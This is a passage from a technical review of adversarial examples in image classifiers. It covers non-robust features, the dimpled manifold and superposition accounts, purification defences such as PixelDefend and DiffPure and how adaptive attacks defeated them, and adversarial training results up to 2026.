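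Nakkiran gives an example of this possibility using an artificial task. The images are entirely black or entirely white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand pixel changes of 90% of the distance from mid-grey to black or white. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, its classification of almost every test image changed after a pixel change of 1% of that distance. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting caused the weakness.

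Nakkiran also considers the definition of non-robust features empty. For any robust feature, one can construct another that agrees with it on all natural images but changes sign on images very close to them. The new feature counts as useful and non-robust, although it corresponds to no faint pattern in the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) likewise describes features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that these cannot explain their experiment's result. If the features were such combinations, an attack would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered images would learn nothing that helps on natural ones. The experiment thus supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

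### The dimpled manifold reading

Shamir and colleagues, who proposed the dimpled manifold model, explain the experiment without assuming that the perturbations carry information about the class. On their flat sheet of cats and guacamole, the boundary passes a small distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole, and the network labels everything above the boundary "cat". The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamole up by 2ε, and the experimenters swap the labels. A new network must put its boundary above the lowered cats, now labelled "guacamole", and below the raised guacamole. If it again leaves a gap of ε, its boundary ends up where the old one was, so it classifies ordinary cats correctly.

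The weak point of this explanation is that it works only if the new network's boundary bends to follow the displaced images. A flat boundary at the height of the original sheet would also separate those images, with a wider gap of 2ε, but it would pass through the ordinary photographs, so the network would do no better than chance on them. Shamir and colleagues illustrate the bent boundary with a schematic drawing for this experiment. They don't regard the two accounts as rivals, and suggest that the directions off the manifold correspond to the non-robust features.

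### Are the patterns useful to other training methods?

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help only networks that learn from labels. They trained networks on a robust and a non-robust collection, like the last two in the table, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden patches of an image, and by removing noise. They tested the features with linear probes and divided each accuracy by that of the same method trained on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods, including training with labels, was 0.79 for the robust collection and 0.31 for the non-robust one.

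Attacks also transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, not real features of the images.

The results show that these patterns have limited generality, but they don't overturn the original finding. The patterns still predicted the correct labels of new photographs, which a purely accidental pattern can't do. Li and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels, so a bias towards that kind of training is unsurprising. A network trained without labels may not learn a faint cue because the cue doesn't help with its training task.

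### Superposition

Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial images largely to the data. Two 2025 papers instead looked at how a network stores what it has learned: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis) and *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues). In these papers, a feature is something the network represents, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of a layer's internal numbers. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer stores more features than that, so some of their directions overlap.

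Suppose feature i is active with strength a_i along a direction v_i of length 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. A photograph activates only a few features strongly, so the interference is usually small enough for the network to suppress with a threshold. An attacker can activate many features slightly and choose their signs so that none of the terms cancel.

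For example, suppose 200 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. A photograph that activates five of them at strength 1, with random signs, typically causes interference of √5 × 0.1, or 0.22. An attack that activates all 200 at strength 0.05 causes 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as fully activating the target feature would. Many small effects add up, as in the linear explanation, but here they do so inside the network. The change looks like noise because most of the features involved have nothing to do with the target class.

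### Evidence for superposition

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 internal dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when fewer are active at once, which let the researchers control superposition, the number of features stored per dimension. Increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training, which made them more robust, reduced superposition.

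Researchers cannot yet control the amount of superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They compared ImageNet networks adversarially trained at different budgets. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions chosen out of many. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. An attack also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but they are indirect, and adversarial training may make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

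Stevinson and colleagues predicted the attack itself. In their artificial task, each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the correct label after any change. A linear network had to squeeze the classes into fewer dimensions. To turn class s into class t, the best attack changes the inputs of each class i in proportion to

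w_i · (w_t − w_s)

where the w's are the directions of the classes inside the network. Real attacks matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change that altered the network's answer then altered the correct label too.

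The same task provides another explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes next to each other in a ring tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They narrowed the layer before the class scores and measured how each attack affected the classes other than the true one and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89. The correlation was 0.16 with ten dimensions and 0.14 in a network with no narrow layer and little weight decay. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to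 fool, so overlap between class directions can't be the main reason. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but these measurements don't cover it. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial images, not that it is necessary.

Raising the weight decay twentyfold cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation to 0.79. Weight decay, one of the remedies for leftover weights, may therefore increase interference. However, the correlation describes the form of an attack and doesn't measure how small a change can fool the network.

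Superposition doesn't yet explain the mislabelled-data experiment in any detail. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate mixtures of useful features, from which a new network can learn, but they didn't test this. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a possible link between the accounts. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stand for robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. But the network was trained to reconstruct its inputs, and the weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so dropping a weak feature added about 900 times less to the squared error than dropping a strong one. The result may depend mainly on that difference in size and may not apply to image classifiers.

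### Faint directions that carry information

The off-manifold account and the non-robust features account are compatible, because a direction in which natural images hardly vary can still carry information about their class. In the example with two measurements, the faint one accounts for only 0.025% of the total variance, but the most accurate classifier gives it 200 times the weight of the coarse one. That classifier gets 98.7% of unaltered images right, and a change with an L2 length of 0.05 reduces this to 1.3%. A classifier that uses only the coarse measurement gets 84% right and loses about one percentage point under the same change. Ilyas and colleagues proved more generally that, for normally distributed classes with a given total variance, attacks do the least harm when the data vary equally in all directions.

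An attack on the faint measurement also takes the image off the manifold. The altered value is normal for the other class, but the visible content still belongs to the original class, and natural images rarely combine the two. Stevinson and colleagues likewise expect that attacks exploiting interference will leave the manifold, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations these attacks use.

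Leftover weights are harder to reconcile with non-robust features in the same direction, because a weight can't keep its random starting value and also reflect what the network has learned about the classes. In directions where images contain little more than rounding noise, training would learn a useful weight as slowly as it removes a useless one. CIFAR-10 images vary enough along typical low-variance directions for training to do both, so non-robust features are the more plausible explanation there.

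The faint checkerboard that attacks add to Kindermans and Staats's squiggle images is probably the opposite case. No training image had such a pattern in its blank background, so the pattern can't have been a clue to whether the curve crosses itself. One could check this by training a new network on mislabelled adversarial squiggles. If the checkerboard is only a by-product of how the original network extrapolates, the new network should do no better than chance on clean squiggles.

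## Moving images back towards natural ones before classifying them

If adversarial images fool a network because they lie off the natural-image manifold, moving them back onto it should restore the correct label. Purification, a defence based on this idea, uses a generative model trained on natural images to make each input look more like them, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The defence therefore also tests the off-manifold claim on real photographs, although a failure may only reflect flaws in the generative model.

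### Scoring an image's probability

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, first checked whether adversarial images look improbable. They used a PixelCNN, a network that reads an image row by row and predicts every colour value from the values before it. For each one it outputs a probability for all 256 levels. Multiplying the probabilities of the levels that actually occur gives the probability of the whole image:

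p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

This number is extremely small, so researchers usually convert it to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.0 bits per dimension, equivalent to choosing each value from eight equally likely levels.

Song and colleagues judged whether an image was unusually improbable by ranking its probability among those of the training images. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images, T = 499 gives a p-value of 0.01. The p-values of natural images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the CIFAR-10 test images nearly were. Adversarial images with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 tended to have lower p-values. The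 difference was clearest for attacks that make larger changes and less clear for those that search for the smallest change that works.

Random noise of the same size also made images improbable. Of 10,000 test images, 175 needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension before the noise was added and 9,874 did afterwards. Yet the classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. Song and colleagues respond that the data don't guarantee this tolerance of noise. A classifier that guessed at random on images above 4.5 bits would get about 90.6% of clean images right but only 11.0% of noisy ones. But real networks don't guess at random on such images, so low probability can't be the reason attacks succeed.

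### What the score measures

A low probability score is also weak evidence that an image is off the manifold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact probability densities, on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Encoding new CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits per dimension, but the house numbers in SVHN, which were not in the training data, took only 2.39. With 3,072 values per image, the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits on average, which means the model gave them higher probability densities. A PixelCNN and a third type of generative model also rated the house numbers as more probable. Images of a single flat colour took the fewest bits, at 0.59 per dimension.

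Nalisnick and colleagues explain that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixels have roughly the same average values but vary less around them. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical sample is about √3,072, or 55, away from the centre. The density at the centre is e^1,536 times higher than at that distance, although practically no sample falls there. An image near the middle of the data can therefore score higher than every real example without resembling any of them. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the scores of both collections, as expected under this explanation.

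The score therefore depends heavily on how smooth and predictable the pixels are. Fine texture is hard to predict whether it comes from gravel, a camera sensor or an attacker's changes. Comparing a photograph with an altered copy is more informative because the content is the same, but random noise lowers the score in that comparison too.

Measures that don't use pixel probability gave conflicting results. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published detectors. One estimated how densely the training images of a class surround a new image in the classifier's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, this estimate was higher for the adversarial image than for the original 80% of the time. Another detector looked for changes along the directions in which images vary least. It worked on MNIST, but only because the border pixels of the digit images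 are nearly always black and attacks lighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference.

All ten detectors failed against attacks designed to evade them. The most resistant one switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the label stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, evading it required changes about five times as large, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones.

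### PixelDefend and other early purifiers

PixelDefend uses the same PixelCNN to adjust the image. It goes through the values in order and replaces each with the most probable level within 16 of the original, given the values it has already replaced. Finding the most probable image overall would take too long, so this method only approximates it, and the adjusted images remained somewhat less probable than clean ones. The attacks could change each value by at most 8 levels, so an adjustment of up to 16 is in principle large enough to undo them completely.

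In the first tests, on CIFAR-10, the strongest attack that Song and colleagues ran reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. Purification raised this to 46%, though it lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Adding a simple form of adversarial training, the main alternative defence, raised accuracy under attack to 70%. But these attacks targeted only the classifier. The researchers also tried attacking the purifier and classifier together, without success. They took this as a sign that successful attacks of this kind are hard to find, and invited others to try.

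The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the purifier with an attack that took it into account, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust. The purifier had made useful gradients hard to compute, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial images still existed. Seven of the nine defences in the study had the same problem.

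Other purifiers did no better. *MagNet* (2017) combines a detector, which rejects images far from the manifold, with an autoencoder that moves the remaining ones towards it. APE-GAN uses a generative network for the same purpose. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated both on at least 99% of images. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the classifier rose only from 0.30 to 0.45 with MagNet and from 0.43 to 0.72 with APE-GAN. Carlini and Wagner also found that APE-GAN moved adversarial images further from the originals, raising the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

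A bad approximation of the manifold could explain all these failures. Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, allows a more direct test. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial MNIST digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged, because they are already on the generator's manifold. The actual defence kept 55% accuracy, but only because its inexact search for the closest output changed the digits. Some of these images may be flaws of the generator. Still, a purifier can return an image exactly to the manifold it has learned and the classifier can still mislabel it.

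### Adding noise and then removing it

Diffusion models produce much better images than these earlier generators. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one in a defence called DiffPure, which has three steps:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random noise. The noisy image is √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where x is the input, ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
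2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the direction in which images become more probable and moves the image that way. The procedure also adds a little fresh noise each time.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 16% of the brightness range, five times the largest change the usual attack budget allows. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images easier to tell apart. This is true of any two distributions, so the proof would hold even if the attacks stayed on the manifold.

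Too little noise leaves the attack intact, and too much destroys the content, so that an image of a cat may become one of a dog. Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it never guarantees that purification brings the image closer to the original.

DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, DiffPure reached 40.93% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 at 4/255. In one of the original experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the noise deterministically raised clean accuracy slightly to 90.79% but lowered robust accuracy to 39.86%, which suggested that randomness mattered.

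### What later tests found

Testing a purifier with many random steps is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, review the later estimates and add their own. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024) computed gradients through the whole procedure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also let the attacker know which random numbers the defence would use, as did Liu and Wei. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The purifiers differ slightly in their settings.

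| Evaluation | Attacker knows the random numbers | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | No | 70.6% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | No | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | No | 45.8% |
| Liu and Wei | No | 59.3% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Yes | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei | Yes | 23.7% |

A real attacker wouldn't know the random numbers, so the figures around 46% are more relevant to security. The lower figures are more useful for judging the off-manifold claim, because they show the effect of purifying the image without the added protection of unpredictability.

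Most of the protection came from unpredictability. When Liu and Wei made adversarial images for one set of random numbers and tested them with another, accuracy was 77.4%. The best attacks for two different sets had an average correlation of only 0.08. The defended network therefore still has many adversarial images under every set, but they differ from set to set. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* likewise concludes that these defences mainly evade effective attack directions and are poor at removing the perturbations.

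### Shrinking the change instead of reversing it

Liu and Wei found that purification moved adversarial CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, from an average distance of 1.08 to 3.64, and made them look less like the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity. The remaining protection therefore doesn't come from restoring the original photograph. As a collection, the purified images did become statistically more like clean photographs, but across several purifiers and noise levels, a closer match did not reliably mean higher robust accuracy. This fits poorly with the off-manifold claim, which implies that making images more natural should make them safer.

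How strongly purification shrinks small differences between images did predict robustness. Liu and Wei purified an image and a slightly altered copy with the same random numbers, then divided the distance between the two results by the distance between the two inputs. They called this ratio the compression rate. At the standard noise level it was 0.231, so purification weakens an attack with a budget of 8/255 to roughly the strength of one with a budget of 1.8/255. The purified image may be far from the original, but the purified versions of the altered and unaltered images end up close together and usually get the same label.

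Stronger compression, meaning a lower compression rate, gave more robustness. With a tenth of the standard number of noise steps, the compression rate was 0.552 and robust accuracy with known random numbers was 0.1%. With one and a half times the standard number, the rate fell to 0.201 and robust accuracy rose to 35.3%. Liu and Wei predicted robust accuracy from the compression rate and the size of the change that fools the undefended classifier. For the standard number of steps they predicted 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

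They then used a simplified model to ask which changes shrink the most. Suppose images follow a bell curve with variance σ² along some direction. A small step of size h towards more probable images multiplies any displacement in that direction by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.01, a displacement along a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its length, while one along a direction of variance 0.0125 keeps only 20%. Purification therefore removes changes in directions where images hardly vary and preserves changes along the manifold. In real diffusion models, random changes shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as the model predicts if the surviving part lies mostly along the manifold. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects it.

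Developers are still trying to add more noise without losing the image's content. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add more noise both before and during denoising, and correct the image along the way to keep it near the input. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, about two percentage points above the previous best, and cut the time per image from 47 seconds to about one. They suggest that the extra noise helps partly by misleading attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. This kind of protection is unrelated to the manifold, and it is the part that earlier evaluations most often overestimated.

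### How well the off-manifold claim does on this test

The repeated overestimates remove most of the evidence that purification once seemed to provide for the off-manifold claim. They don't count against the claim itself, because they occurred when tests missed adversarial images, and that doesn't show where those images lie.

Purification still gives some protection when the attacker knows the random numbers. This is some support for the off-manifold explanation, because an undefended network's accuracy at this budget is close to zero and purification mainly shrinks off-manifold changes. But other explanations predict the same improvement. If many small effects add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, making each of them four times smaller should help whether or not the image has left the manifold. Purification would also shrink faint patterns that carry real information about the class.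 Accuracy is still only 17% to 24%, but the attacks that succeeded may also have left the manifold, because purification leaves about a quarter of an off-manifold change in place.

Attacks designed to look more natural are stronger evidence that adversarial images don't have to leave the manifold. *TARO* (2026) tested purifiers against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, broad changes which stay closer to the statistics of natural images. A version of DiffPure kept 0.0% accuracy, while TARO's own purifier was considerably more accurate. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so its perturbations may be larger than those in the other tests, and the comparison isn't exact. The result still fits Liu and Wei's finding that purification preserves changes along the manifold.

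A purifier that removed nearly all off-manifold change, without relying on secret random numbers, would test the off-manifold claim much better. If the claim is right, robust accuracy should then be close to clean accuracy. If many attacks still succeeded within the usual budget, they would have to be moving images along the manifold.

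## Training on the worst images near each photograph

Purification moves an altered image back towards the region that training covered, whereas adversarial training extends that region by training the network on altered images with their correct labels. If adversarial images fool the network because they lie in a part of pixel space that training didn't cover, training on that part should fix the problem.

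### The worst image within the budget

The standard method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training images themselves, they minimised it on the worst allowed version of each image:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the weights, x is an image with label y, E is the average over images, and δ is any change within the budget. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training on the results of that attack. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the loop has four steps:

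1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each one.
2. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original. Do this seven times.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, using the original labels.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the weights have changed.

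If the loss were small even for the worst δ, no attack within the budget could succeed. But the seven steps find just one bad δ, and nobody can check every δ. A budget of 8/255 allows 17 levels for most pixel values, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3072, or about 10^3,780, versions within the budget.

To test how good this search is, Mądry and colleagues started attacks from 100,000 random points around the same image. The attacks ended at clearly different images but reached nearly the same loss. A photograph therefore seems to have many nearby images that are about equally harmful, and training on whichever one the search finds is a reasonable substitute for training on the worst. A single large step is not a good enough search, because at large budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow range of images those attacks produce and had no resistance to attacks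 with many steps.

With ordinary training, their CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same attack would reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to close to zero. Training on the worst nearby images clearly helped, but more than half of the test images still had a misclassified version within the budget.

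### Why small surroundings need a larger network and more data

Suppose a straight line can separate two groups of dots on a sheet of paper. If we draw a square around each dot to represent the budget, the line will probably cut through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids them all has to bend around them, and a network needs more weights to represent it.

Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small convolutional network. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under adversarial training they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the attacked images.

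More weights don't solve the problem of new photographs, though. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that balls around the training points may cover very little of the region around the manifold. Adding training images covers more of it, so researchers now generate millions of extra CIFAR-10 images with diffusion models. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks whose design allows some robustness to be proved, reports that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to the provable accuracy. The amount of data needed for further gains therefore grows quickly, and adversarial training is already slow. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

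### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each of the four lists, along with the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network for the same images.

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean |
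|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four use *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step after adversarial training. This step blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average value, so faint changes to the image have less effect on later layers.

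Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, from October 2026, still gives 74% as the best robust accuracy at 8/255. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model's internal features as an additional training aid, which raised a mid-sized network's robust accuracy only from 67.3% to 67.9%.

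On ImageNet, scale has brought larger gains. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and finished with a short period at full size. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the best leaderboard entry, and 83.9% clean accuracy. They saw no sign that the gains from scale were levelling off, but larger networks needed more varied data to show a clear benefit. Their second-largest design was only 0.2 percentage points more robust than the next size down when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and 2.2 points more robust when trained on 13 million.

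Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the list, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The idea that networks were merely untrained near photographs doesn't predict this loss, since learning the right answers there need not worsen the answers on the photographs. A lack of capacity could explain it. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues could too, because a network that stops using faint but informative patterns will make more mistakes on clean images.

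### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated what larger networks and more data could achieve on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, then fitted the loss with a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

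N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Even for perfect images, the fitted E was well above zero, corresponding to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Their best network reached 73.7% after training on 300 million different generated images, which took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. According to the formula, getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate assumes current methods and is a very long extrapolation, to about a billion times the computation of their best run. The researchers beat the previous record by about one percentage point just by choosing a better balance of network size and data, with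 the same amount of computation as the record holder and a network less than a third as large.

The researchers also examined why accuracy might level off at 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions of these images with an average accuracy of about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%. The researchers classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, the network and most of the human labellers gave the same wrong label, such as a different animal.

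The close match between the human estimate and the formula's limit may be a coincidence, since the first relies on three labellers and the second on a long extrapolation. The invalid images matter more for the off-manifold claim. An attack that turns a horse into something people take for another animal has moved the image at least partly along the manifold. This would be expected if adversarial training had made the network resistant to many of the easier changes that move images off the manifold. But 1,902 of the 2,629 successful attacks left an image that still showed the right object. After removing the invalid images from the test, the network's accuracy rises only to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

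### Attacks that also change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how people respond to attacks on robust networks. They made adversarial images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and against versions adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed the images to 119 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose one of nine animal groups, such as dog, frog or crab.

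Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. But when the researchers attacked the network trained with a budget of 3 and allowed an L2 change of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. In a second experiment, they chose a target group in advance, and viewers picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. In follow-up tests of the first effect, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on people getting only a glance.

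A change of length 30 is large for an adversarial attack. It typically alters each value by about 8% of the brightness range and is about five times as long as the longest change that a budget of 4/255 permits. Still, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is 130, and people's judgements were not affected by random changes of length 30 or by blending the image with a real photograph of the target group within the same budget. So the network had found unusually efficient ways to change what people see. People were still less sensitive to these changes than a second robust network, and needed changes about twice as large before their answers shifted as often as the network's.

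This doesn't show that the altered images are natural. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise, viewers still chose the target group 70% of the time, although the pictures often looked unconvincing. Viewers had to pick one of nine animals, so they could agree with the network even about an image that no camera would produce.

### Why the gradients look meaningful

The gradient with respect to the pixels looks like noise for an ordinary network, but for a robust network it tends to trace the outlines and parts of objects. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2023) proposes off-manifold robustness as the explanation. If moving off the manifold barely changes a network's output, the gradient has almost no component in those directions, so it points mostly along the manifold, towards a different natural image.

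Most directions in image space lead off the manifold, so a network must be much less sensitive to each of them for a large share of its gradient to lie along the manifold. Suppose CIFAR-10 images have 30 intrinsic dimensions out of 3,072. A network equally sensitive in every direction would have only about 1% of its gradient's squared length along the manifold. For that share to reach half, the network would have to be about ten times less sensitive to a typical off-manifold direction than to one along the manifold.

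The non-robust features explanation also predicts meaningful gradients, because a network that ignores faint patterns must rely on things people can see. Confining the attacks used in training to the manifold would better distinguish the explanations. If adversarial training works by covering the space off the manifold, this restriction should weaken the protection against ordinary attacks.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, tried something close to this on collections in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They penalised training attacks for straying from an estimated manifold for each class, and accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than with ordinary adversarial training. This is weak evidence against the off-manifold account, because the estimated manifold lies in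 the network's internal features, not in pixel space, and the method also spaces the classes more evenly. The paper's formula for training the manifold generators also pairs random inputs with random images of the class. A generator that fits this formula best outputs the class average every time, in which case the penalty only measures distance from a single point.

### Outside the trained budget

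Protection weakens when an attack exceeds the limit used in training or makes a different type of change. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack of that size. Its accuracy fell sharply soon after the changes exceeded 0.3. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at that size, but the drop came well before it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also concluded that this kind of training protects mainly against the types of attack used in it.

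The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' largest network depended on the type of attack. Trained only against L-infinity attacks of 4/255, it kept 70.4% accuracy under L2 attacks of length 2. This is understandable, because the training limit already allowed L2 changes of up to about 6. Under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, accuracy was 46.7%. The L1 limit was 75, whereas changing every value by 4/255 adds up to about 2,360. An L1 attack therefore makes a far smaller total change, but it can concentrate that change on a few pixels, which the training never covered. Scale also helped against L1 attacks, since the best earlier network in their comparison kept only 33.8%.

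Adversarial training does not cover images far from any photograph. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines how large a region of pixel space robust networks still assign to each class.

Robustness also fades when people reuse a network for a new task, which is known as transfer learning. RobustBench lists transfer learning among the applications of robust networks, citing Salman and colleagues (2020). Robust networks' features rely less on faint patterns in photographs, so they might well suit other kinds of image, although the networks' lower clean accuracy is a disadvantage. But the robustness can be lost in fine-tuning. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) lists three CIFAR-10 networks that had adversarial training during pretraining but only ordinary training during fine-tuning. They classified 79% to 87% of clean images correctly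 but only 3% to 18% under a 20-step attack. A vision transformer with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about 13 million images, wasn't robust after fine-tuning either. It classified 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under the strongest attacks.

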